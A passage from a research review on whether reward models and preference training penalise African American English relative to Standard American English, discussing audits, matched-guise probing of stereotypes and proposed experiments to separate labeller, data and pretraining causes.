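| SAE grammar, typing errors | It is known only to hte owner of hte device. |

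If the version with AAE grammar and standard spelling scored as high as SAE, spelling rather than grammar would account for the gap. If "deh" lowered the score as much as "hte", the model would probably be treating PhonATe's spellings as typing errors. If AAE grammar lowered the score even with standard spelling, that would be good evidence of a dialect penalty. Researchers would also need to include a paraphrase in SAE, in case any change to a familiar text scores lower.

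Most of this would take little extra work or computing. Mire and colleagues applied VALUE before PhonATe, so their procedure already produces the version with AAE grammar and standard spelling. They estimate that repeating their whole audit would take fewer than 50 GPU hours.

The experiment would still depend on VALUE's rules, which can produce correct AAE sentences that nobody would write in a chatbot answer. A better test would have AAE speakers answer real prompts in their own grammar and spelling, then rewrite the answers in SAE without changing the tone. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting human-written pairs in this format. The reward model could then score each answer against a prompt, which the tweets lacked, and machine-made spellings would not affect the scores.

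## Does the reward gap come from the labels, from missing data or from the pretrained model?

Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the three possible causes. The evidence so far best fits a combination in which preference data contain too little AAE to train a reward model to score it, so the pretrained model's biases remain after training. Labellers' bias may add to the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

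### The same answer to a question in two dialects

Elle gave ten public reward models 1,200 problems in algorithms, maths, logic and planning, each with its correct answer. Every problem had an SAE version and a version written by AAE speakers. Elle paired both versions with the same answer, so that only the dialect of the question differed, and subtracted the AAE score from the SAE score.

In the table, a positive gap means the answer scored higher under the SAE question. The effect sizes are calculated from Elle's test statistics. Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, and Skywork and QRM are other series of public reward models.

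| Reward model | Starting model | Average gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Qwen 3 8B | +0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | +0.41 | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen 3 4B | +0.32 | 0.22 |
| QRM | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 70B | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skywork | Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
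| QRM | Gemma 2 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Eight of the ten gaps are statistically significant, with five favouring the SAE question and three the AAE question. The direction also depends on the type of problem. Averaged over the models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 points higher under SAE questions, while answers to planning and logic problems scored 0.14 and 0.08 points higher under AAE questions. Maths problems showed no significant gap.

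Elle calls the effects uniformly small, with none above 0.25, but that limit applies to the averages for each type of problem. The table shows larger effects for individual models. The averages also combine models that score on very different scales, so the models with the widest scales dominate them.

### Why a gap between two questions may mean little

Elle concludes that reward models have incoherent dialect preferences. But the mixed signs could also come from the way reward models learn. Take any reward model *r* and add a number *c*(*x*) that depends on the prompt alone, so that *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*). The new model predicts exactly the same choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences within one prompt. Write *x*_S for a question in SAE and *x*_A for the same question in AAE. Then

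$$r'(x_S,y)-r'(x_A,y)=\big[r(x_S,y)-r(x_A,y)\big]+\big[c(x_S)-c(x_A)\big]$$

Elle's gap can therefore differ between the two models by any amount.

Suppose a model scores the right answer 5 and a wrong one 3 when the question is in SAE, and 4.5 and 2.5 when it is in AAE. Elle's gap is +0.5. Adding one point to both AAE scores changes the gap to −0.5. Both before and after this change, the model gives the right answer an 88% chance of beating the wrong one in either dialect.

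Prompts do shift scores in practice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the Skywork model at the top of the table on pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, which should not have affected the answer. The model scored identical answers higher when the prompts were about white people and men.

These shifts in a prompt's general score level do carry some information about how good its answers are, even though the Bradley-Terry formula does not require them to. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), six reward models picked the best 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before selection made the selected answers between 0.07 and 0.33 points less helpful, depending on the model.

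Elle's gaps could matter where developers use scores this way to filter a dataset that spans many prompts. A developer who kept only the examples that the Skywork model at the top of the table scored highly would discard more good answers to AAE questions than to SAE ones. Ordinary preference training, however, compares answers to the same prompt, so a shift that affects every answer equally does not change which one scores higher.

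A small change to Elle's experiment would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers could score a wrong answer (*y*⁻) alongside the right one (*y*⁺) and compare the margins:

$$\big[r(x_S,y^+)-r(x_S,y^-)\big]-\big[r(x_A,y^+)-r(x_A,y^-)\big]$$

Each bracket involves only one prompt, so *c*(*x*) cancels. A positive result would mean that the model separates right answers from wrong ones less clearly when the question is in AAE. Elle's problems are multiple-choice, so they already include wrong answers. Demir and colleagues found that the advantage of the "white" prompt was larger for answers that a language model had written for that prompt. A shift applied equally to every answer could not produce that difference, so this finding passes the same kind of test.

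Developers could also avoid the problem by collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers to be for the same prompt. With enough comparisons across prompts, all the scores would share a scale.

### Fitting the two audits together

Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer instead of the question, and all 17 of their reward models scored SAE answers higher. This does not contradict Elle's results, because a reward model can score SAE answers higher even if the dialect of the question doesn't affect its scores.

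The texts also differed, which may matter more. People wrote Elle's AAE, whereas Mire and colleagues found a uniform result across models only with machine-converted answers. Their models also disagreed on human-written texts, and differences between prompts cannot explain this because those texts all had the same empty prompt. There may therefore be no general penalty to attribute to the labels, missing data or the pretrained model, only leanings that differ between models.

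Elle's other test of reward models also used a fixed prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The models scored single tokens (words or word fragments) as answers. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens that appeared only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For AAE alone, nine of the ten models scored the dialect tokens higher, with an average effect size of 0.24.

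This is evidence against a simple penalty on AAE vocabulary, but only weak evidence of a preference for it, because the two lists are not translations of each other. "Lil" may just be a less strange answer to that question than an instruction from a maths problem. The test also can't detect an effect of grammar, because a dropped *is* leaves no fragment to score and habitual *be* uses a word that SAE also has.

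### What sparse data leave undecided

Missing data alone don't predict a penalty against AAE, though they are often described as a cause of bias against it. Let *k* be the number of points a reward model takes off an answer for being in AAE. When both answers in a pair are in SAE, neither *k* nor a labeller's dislike of AAE affects the comparison.

If every training pair is like this, a model that takes two points off for AAE fits the data exactly as well as one that takes nothing off or adds two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that preference data do not fully determine a reward model outside the cases they cover.

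Something other than the data must then determine *k*. If chance determined it, for example through the order of the training examples, *k* would differ each time a developer retrained the same model, and the penalties would scatter around zero. If the pretrained model determined it, *k* would stay about the same from run to run. The penalties on human-written AAE have mixed signs, which fits either possibility. Each published model comes from a single training run, so the audits can't be used to distinguish between the two.

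Estimating *k* might not take much data. If the two answers in each pair are equally good and differ only in dialect, *n* pairs give an estimate of *k* with a standard error of about 2/√*n* when *k* is near zero. Four hundred pairs would give a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 points. This is the best case, since a real reward model has billions of adjustable weights and may learn to ignore dialect only in the kinds of answers it was trained on.

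Could a reward model learn enough about AAE from pairs in SAE? Elle's work on gradients, the corrections that a model would learn from each text, suggests that less carries over than one might expect. When a model takes a small training step on text A, its loss (prediction error) on text B changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$$

where *g* is each text's gradient and η is the size of the step. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more a lesson from A helps with B.

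Elle measured that similarity in nine pretrained models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35. Two different problems in SAE scored higher, at 0.57.

That comparison sounds worse for AAE than it is. Problems from the same benchmark share stock phrases and a layout, which probably raises the similarity between different SAE problems. Capitalizing random letters reduced the similarity to 0.34 without changing the words or their meaning, so the measure mostly reflects the surface of a text. The comparison suggests that training on SAE helps a model less with AAE than with more SAE, but not that the model has learned anything bad about AAE. Elle also measured gradients for predicting text, and the gradients for scoring answers could behave differently.

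### What the pretrained model brings

The loss gap between AAE and SAE averaged 0.56 nats per token and was similar in all nine of Elle's pretrained models, ranging from 0.47 to 0.66. Elle also trained a simple classifier to identify a problem's dialect from the internal state of nine instruction-tuned models, and it was right at least 99% of the time. A reward model normally computes its score from this kind of internal state, so it probably starts training with a dialect signal already available. Training may or may not make the score depend on that signal.

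Elle tested whether the accuracy gap between AAE and SAE came from tokenizers, the programs that split text into fragments before a model reads it. Tokenizers divide AAE into slightly more pieces than SAE. When Elle made the models read one character at a time, the gap on the problems widened for five models and narrowed for four. The difficulty with AAE therefore appears to come mostly from what the models have learned.

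Christian and colleagues have the best evidence that reward models keep such leanings. Before training their own reward models, they studied ten that other developers had published. Across 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever, a model's preference for words about relationships or achievement depended on whether it was built on Gemma or Llama, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to 82 nouns before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size.

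The training runs adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. More thorough retraining might erase more of what a model inherited from pretraining. But the published reward models also showed the split, so it does not depend on this training method alone.

If reward models inherit differences in word probability, they could inherit the difference between AAE and SAE. A gap of 0.56 nats per token adds up to 56 nats over a 100-token answer. If 1% of that gap carried over into the reward score, the SAE version would score 0.56 points higher and be preferred about 64% of the time. The 1% is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for dialect.

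Elle's table contains a hint, which the paper does not discuss, that reward models may inherit the gap from their pretrained models. Four of the models belong to the Skywork V2 series, whose members share a training pipeline but start from different pretrained models. The two built on Qwen have clear gaps in favour of SAE questions (+0.32 and +0.48). Of the two built on Llama, one has a negligible gap (−0.03) and the other has a small gap in the opposite direction (−0.22).

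Elle argues against a fixed effect of the pretrained model, because the gap in Ai2's Llama 8B models flips from +0.41 to −0.19 with instruction tuning. But instruction tuning came before the reward training, so the two reward models had different starting points and each could have inherited its gap from its own. Inheritance is harder to square with the three reward models built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, since two favour AAE questions and one very slightly favours SAE questions. All of these gaps are between prompts, so even if the starting model determines them, they may be weak evidence of how a reward model ranks answers.

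### Where the pretrained model could have learned it

Pretraining collections contain very little AAE, and much of what they contain poorly reflects how people use it. Deas and colleagues had AAE speakers check texts from C4. The speakers thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in C4's standard version were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others were company posts imitating AAE or forum posts exaggerating it. At least 12% of the documents that the dialect classifier identified as AAE shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material could learn to associate AAE with songs and advertising but not with helpful answers to questions.

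Filtering removes some of the rest. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a block list. Counts by Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 37% of the documents classified as AAE, compared with 8% of all documents. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters, including that list, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Their two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in their sample. The study looked at mentions of social groups, not dialect, and its sample deliberately included many cases where automated systems disagreed, but the result still suggests that such filters discard a lot of harmless text.

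Many developers now use trained models as filters. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to keep SAE web pages than AAE ones. However, they chose the test pages by high scores from the dialect classifier, which often flags pages without any AAE features, so some of the filters may have been right to reject those pages.

The scarcity and poor quality of AAE examples in pretraining data could explain why pretrained models predict AAE poorly and associate it with particular settings. That doesn't show that a reward model built on such a model will give AAE answers lower scores. To show this, researchers would have to change the amount of AAE in pretraining and measure the reward gap afterwards.

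### Familiar style as a rival explanation

A reward model might score AAE below SAE because it favours text typical of language models, which seldom write AAE, and not because of the dialect itself. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the RewardBench test set, reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data.

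Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such preferences in five reward models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median of the other models' values to measure how closely the answer matched that model's particular style. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. On average, style was thus associated with about 1% of the variation in how answers ranked, and in the strongest cases with 4% to 16%.

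Some of those correlations were negative, so the reward models penalised some familiar styles and rewarded others. The subtraction also removes much of what matters for AAE, because an AAE answer is improbable under every language model and most of its unfamiliarity cancels out. Fein and colleagues also pooled answers to 2,400 different prompts, so part of the correlation could come from differences between prompts. The study makes it plausible that style affects reward, but it does not measure a penalty for text that is improbable under every language model.

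If such a penalty exists, it could come from the pretrained model or from the preference data. Suppose the winning answers in a dataset mostly came from stronger language models that write polished SAE, and the losing ones from weaker models that write less smoothly. Even if every label were correct, the reward model could learn to treat polished SAE as a sign of quality. It would then give AAE answers lower scores, although no labeller had ever rejected one.

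Researchers could test this explanation by scoring answers that are unusual in other ways, such as chatty SAE or SAE in the style of a nineteenth-century letter. If these lost as many points as AAE answers with the same content, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the loss. A larger loss for AAE would indicate a reaction to the dialect itself.

### Isolating the labels

The direct test of labellers, proposed at the start, is to have AAE speakers and other people label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Some pairs would need one answer in each dialect. Otherwise *k* would cancel, and the two reward models could match even if their labellers disagreed. Each model would also need to be trained several times to show how much the gap varies by chance.

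This change and two others would help to separate the possible causes. The table shows, for each cause, what we would expect of the gap between an AAE answer and an SAE answer to the same prompt if that cause acted alone.

| Change | Labellers cause the gap | Missing data leave it to chance | Pretrained model causes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers relabel the same pairs | Shrinks | Little change | Little change |
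| Retrain with the examples in a new random order | Little change | Changes in size or direction | Little change |
| Start from a model pretrained on more natural AAE | Little change | Changes unpredictably | Shrinks |

The last change is better than swapping Llama for Gemma, as Christian and colleagues did, because a swap shows only the biases that differ between the two pretrained models. If both disfavoured AAE equally, the gap would stay the same after the swap, and researchers could wrongly blame the labellers.

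*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports the closest published experiment to the relabelling test. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and fine-tuned language models on feedback from different social groups. On measures of emotional awareness and toxicity, models trained on white participants' feedback scored 4.7 percentage points better than those trained on Black participants' feedback.

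So the choice of raters can noticeably change a trained model, which the labeller route requires. But the study grouped people by race, not by whether they spoke AAE, and it did not measure how the model treated AAE. A better toxicity score is not necessarily an improvement for AAE speakers if the measure itself penalises their dialect. The result makes the labeller route more credible but does not show that it operates for dialect.

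The relabelling experiment would be affordable. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models from pretrained models with only two or three billion parameters. Most of the money would go to recruiting AAE speakers and writing pairs of answers that they consider natural.

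## What does preference training do to a finished model's treatment of dialect?

A reward model that scores AAE answers low should make a chatbot write less AAE. It won't necessarily change how well the chatbot understands AAE or what qualities it associates with AAE speakers, but most experiments on trained models have measured one of those two things. A simple calculation is the best starting point for estimating the effect on a chatbot's own writing.

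### How a mild preference can grow in training

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of request in AAE 10% of the time before preference training. Labellers compare equally good AAE and SAE answers and choose the SAE one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model that best fits these choices scores SAE answers ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than AAE answers.

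Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are, and λ is the KL weight. The best possible model under this objective is the one in the formula from Christian and colleagues given at the start, with λ equal to 1/β. For an AAE answer *y*_A and an SAE answer *y*_S, it gives

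$$\frac{\pi(y_A\mid x)}{\pi(y_S\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_S\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_S)}{\lambda}\right)$$

With a KL weight of 0.1, the exponential is 1.5⁻¹⁰. The odds of an AAE answer fall about 58-fold, from 1:9 to about 1:519, so AAE drops from 10% of answers to about 0.2%.

| KL weight | Factor by which the odds of AAE fall | Share of answers in AAE |
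|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 0.003% |

At a weight of 1, a chatbot that began with an even split between the dialects would end up using AAE 40% of the time, as often as the labellers chose it. At any lower weight, it would be more one-sided than the labellers. At a weight of 0.1, it would use AAE only about 2% of the time. DPO has the same optimum.

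The example assumes that the reward model learned the 0.41-point lead exactly, which takes many pairs with one answer in each dialect, and real datasets seem to have few. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the two answers are otherwise equally good. An AAE answer whose content was better by 0.41 points would have no disadvantage.

The weakest assumption may be that the chatbot writes enough AAE for training to affect it. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If the model writes AAE 10% of the time, about 34% of groups of four will contain both dialects. If it writes AAE 0.1% of the time, only about 0.4% will. A penalty on AAE has no effect in a group of four SAE answers. Training could therefore remove AAE from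 a model that uses it occasionally, while barely affecting a model that almost never uses it.

### What happened when researchers steered models away from "toxic" text

Before chatbots were common, Xu, Pathak and colleagues used four methods to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write less toxic text (*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, 2021). All four methods relied on a large set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

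The simplest method continued GPT-2's training on comments labelled non-toxic. PPLM adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote, using a toxicity classifier to steer it toward less toxic text. GeDi combined GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the comments. The last method had GPT-2 write ten continuations and kept the one the classifier rated least toxic. This is very close to using a reward model to pick the best of ten answers, except that the score comes from toxicity labels.

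The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each step of a text. When it is high, the text is hard for the model to predict, and the model is unlikely to write anything like it. Before any steering, perplexity was about three times as high for the AAE tweets as for the rewrites. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, which works much like lowering the KL weight above, the ratio rose to almost 400. The gap in loss grew from about 1.1 nats per token to about 6.

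Perplexity is extremely sensitive to this kind of steering, so the 400-fold figure for GeDi doesn't mean that GPT-2 became 400 times worse at AAE in practice. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity became nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength when they compared GeDi with the other methods. Crowd workers also noticed a difference when they read the openings of 50 AAE tweets and 50 SAE ones and compared a steered continuation of each with ordinary GPT-2's. Steering reduced toxicity, but it lowered the quality of the writing more after AAE openings than after SAE ones. All four methods tended to change the subject after AAE. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

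Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because toxicity datasets associate AAE with toxicity. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the steering with corrected labels. The training comments also came from a different source than the test tweets, and they acknowledge that this mismatch probably caused part of the damage. If the comments contained little AAE, the mismatch would have been greater for AAE tweets, even with perfect labels.

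### A bias that stayed in the reward model

A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after each stage of training, including Starling, a chatbot whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences. The researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used Starling's reward model to score an answer naming each of 181 countries.

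The reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll. Preference training did not transfer this ranking to the Starling chatbot. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to the same answers, the result correlated poorly with the reward model's ranking and closely with that of Mistral, the pretrained model Starling was built on. They suggest that preference training did not include questions of this kind, so the reward model's ranking of countries never affected the chatbot.

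The same could be true of AAE if few training prompts lead a model to write it. But dialect might come up more often than opinions about countries, since a chatbot gives those only when asked, while any casual answer might include a "gonna" or drop an *is*. A reward model that gives such forms lower scores could affect training on every answer that contains them.

Finished chatbots use very little AAE, and the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* leaned towards SAE continuations, but results for finished models can't show how much preference training contributed to this. Researchers could find out by counting AAE features in a model's replies just before and just after preference training.

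Ryan and colleagues measured how training affects a model's understanding of dialects, though they tested US, Indian and Nigerian English rather than AAE. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. Each transcript stopped just before the right guess, and the model had to name the word. The pretrained models did about equally badly in every dialect. Llama 2 got around 5% of the words right, and Mistral got around 8%.

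Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before preference training begins, opened a gap between English dialects. One fine-tuned version of Mistral gained 36.3 percentage points on US English, 27.9 on Nigerian English and 20.3 on Indian English. Preference training then changed little, and its one clear effect was a further gain for US English in Zephyr, another Mistral-based chatbot. Across the chatbots, the largest gap between dialects after training was 17.1 points.

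Fine-tuning improved the model for all three groups of speakers, and it may not have created the gap. A model that gets 8% right has mostly failed to learn the task, so it will do equally badly in every dialect, whatever it has learned about them. Fine-tuning may have taught Mistral to play the game and so exposed a difference left by pretraining. For AAE, the more useful result is that preference training was the least influential stage.

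### What models associate with AAE speakers

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied attitudes to accents and dialects with the matched-guise test. Participants hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers. Because the message doesn't change, differences in the judgements reflect attitudes to the way of speaking. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called their version matched-guise probing.

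They put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its SAE partner begins "I am so happy". For each adjective *t*, the association score is

$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{AAE text } i)}{P(t\mid \text{SAE text } i)}$$

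A positive score means the adjective is more probable after AAE than after SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 0.1, the adjective is about 11% more probable after AAE. The researchers used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as several of the studies above, plus 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, and tested 12 versions of five models.

In the three oldest models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5), the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five adjectives that Americans surveyed in 1933 and 1951 most often chose for African Americans. When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting AAE, the adjectives were much more positive in all the models. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the top adjectives for Black people were all favourable, such as "brilliant", while those for AAE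 speakers were all unfavourable.

The bias also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of SAE users. No court would decide cases this way, but where the tweets were matched, their content can't explain the gap.

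Hofmann and colleagues repeated the probing with noisy text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and found that neither a general bias against non-standard text nor one against dialects could explain the stereotypes. Single features of AAE, such as habitual *be* or a missing *is*, were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. These results are better evidence of a reaction to AAE itself than the reward model audits provide.

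The study compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback does. It measured how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2. It also measured stereotype strength, which is how much more strongly the model associated the group with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
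|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, prompt names race | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Favourability, prompt quotes AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
| Stereotype strength, prompt names race | 0.14 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, prompt quotes AAE | 0.15 | 0.19 | No |

The difference in favourability between the two kinds of prompt grew from 1.37 to 2.08, because the model became much more positive about Black people and hardly changed towards AAE speakers. The comparison in the table doesn't support the claim that human feedback makes dialect prejudice worse, since the rise from 0.15 to 0.19 could easily be chance. People sometimes cite the paper for that claim, however, and its discussion does mention "stronger covert" prejudice in models trained this way.

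The comparison also covers only two models. GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in other ways, including extra training on computer code, so human feedback may not account for everything in the table. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the covert stereotypes survived because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike.

### Running the training and measuring again

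In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran preference training themselves on one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and applied matched-guise probing before and after, which a comparison of OpenAI's products could not do. Their main preference data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which came from the mostly white workers described earlier.

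They tested DPO, RLOO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) separately. ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from the pairs, but it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each trained model, they plotted the association scores of about 80 traits against how favourable people consider those traits. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 produced a U-shape, with very bad and very good traits associated with AAE and neutral ones with SAE. The U-shape remained under all three methods, and the paper concludes that preference training barely changes covert bias.

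The averages in the paper's appendix are less reassuring than the word "barely" suggests. The table below gives the scores for unfavourable and favourable traits. The last two columns show the unfavourable score minus the favourable score for traits, and the low-prestige score minus the high-prestige score for jobs, so a larger number means a more negative portrayal of AAE speakers.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference, traits | Difference, jobs |
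|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta's own chatbot version) | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Before training, unfavourable traits were about 42% more likely after AAE than after SAE. After DPO they were about 73% more likely, while the figure for favourable traits hardly changed and the difference for jobs quadrupled. In these results, training did not reduce the bias, and DPO increased it. However, each result comes from a single training run and the averages have no margins of error, so the smaller increases may be due to chance.

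Meta's Instruct version went through far more training than Barnhart and colleagues were able to do. Its line is the flattest of all in the matched-text test, but this is because the model associates nearly every trait, good or bad, more with SAE. It still ranks bad traits above good ones for AAE speakers, and by a wider margin than the pretrained model does.

To check how much their own training had changed the models, the researchers used two reward models to score 1,000 answers from each trained model. On the reward model OffsetBias-RM-8B, pretrained Llama 3 averaged −6.84. DPO raised this to −6.32, but ORPO lowered it to −7.00 and RLOO to −7.10. Meta's Instruct version scored −4.74.

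The RLOO result is odd because, according to the paper's main text, RLOO used OffsetBias-RM-8B as its reward model. If so, training lowered the score it was meant to raise. An appendix lists a different reward model, ArmoRM, whose score rose by only about a sixteenth of the difference between pretrained Llama 3 and Instruct. Either way, the RLOO run was too weak to show much about how reinforcement learning affects dialect bias.

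OffsetBias-RM-8B is one of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues audited, and it preferred SAE on both converted and human-written text. A chatbot trained heavily to score well on it would be a good place to look for bias passing from a reward model to a finished model. The test would need to count how often the chatbot wrote AAE, whereas matched-guise probing measures what it associates with people who write AAE.

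### Fine-tuning first, and other variations

Developers normally fine-tune a model on example answers before preference training. Barnhart and colleagues tested this order by fine-tuning on 100,000 examples before DPO. Trait scores on matched texts changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.18 for DPO alone, and the changes varied much less from trait to trait. The researchers say that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. If that's right, preference data are even less likely to correct a prejudice in a normal training pipeline than when DPO is used alone.

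The run with fine-tuning may have moved the model less simply because it made fewer updates. According to the paper's list of settings, that run used batches of 16 examples and the run without fine-tuning used batches of 8, so one pass over the same data would make half as many updates. The two runs also used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into updates.

The same problem affects the test on a second pretrained model, Mistral 7B. Its trait scores moved by only 0.04 on average. Its biases may be harder to change, but this run also used batches of 16, and neither reward model scored Mistral's answers any higher after training. The researchers acknowledge that their settings may explain some of the difference between Mistral and Llama.

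The overall pattern changed little when the preference training used three passes over Anthropic's data instead of one, a safety dataset from Peking University, or 200,000 examples from the data behind OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When the AAE and SAE tweets were not translations of each other, almost every model in the study still matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

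In one variation, Barnhart and colleagues put AAE into the preference data. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into AAE, then ran DPO on either the translations alone or an equal mix of translations and originals. Their prompt illustrated the style they wanted by changing "I didn't mean to" to "I ain't mean to".

| Average change in association score | Original data | Half translated | All translated |
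|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, matched texts | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Traits, unmatched texts | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| Jobs, matched texts | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Jobs, unmatched texts | −0.24 | +0.16 | +0.33 |

Training data with more AAE mostly produced a bigger shift towards AAE, though on matched texts the original data moved the trait scores just as far. The researchers suggest that longer training of this kind could change biases. But the trait scores are averages over all the traits, so "cruel" counts as much as "kind". If every adjective on the list became more probable after AAE, the change would be positive, but the model would be no less prejudiced. The shift is easier to welcome for jobs, since the original data had made the model less likely to associate AAE speakers with any job at all.

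These data are unlikely to help much because the researchers translated whole conversations, so both answers in a pair are in AAE. Dialect then cancels out of the comparison, as it does when both answers are in SAE. Such pairs can teach a model which of two AAE answers is better, but not that an AAE answer is as good as an SAE one. The quality of the translations is also unknown, since the paper reports no check by AAE speakers.

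### Later tests of finished models

The contrast that Hofmann and colleagues found persists in newer models. It appears in Törnberg's 2026 results for names and dialect, and Kondapally and colleagues also found dialect prejudice. Törnberg argues that a bias shared by models from nine organisations can't come from any one company's training. That seems right, but the gap between SAE and AAE texts in professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 percentage points across models. Differences that large suggest that something about how developers build a model greatly affects the size of the gap, though nobody has yet identified what.

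One theory is that safety training teaches models to watch for explicit mentions of race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and chatbot versions of Llama 3 70B. Asked directly whether "black" goes with things like guilt and weapons, the pretrained model agreed 49.6% of the time and the chatbot 8.1%. In an indirect test, which involved pairing "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the pretrained model gave "black" the negative word 64.1% of the time and the chatbot 91.4%.

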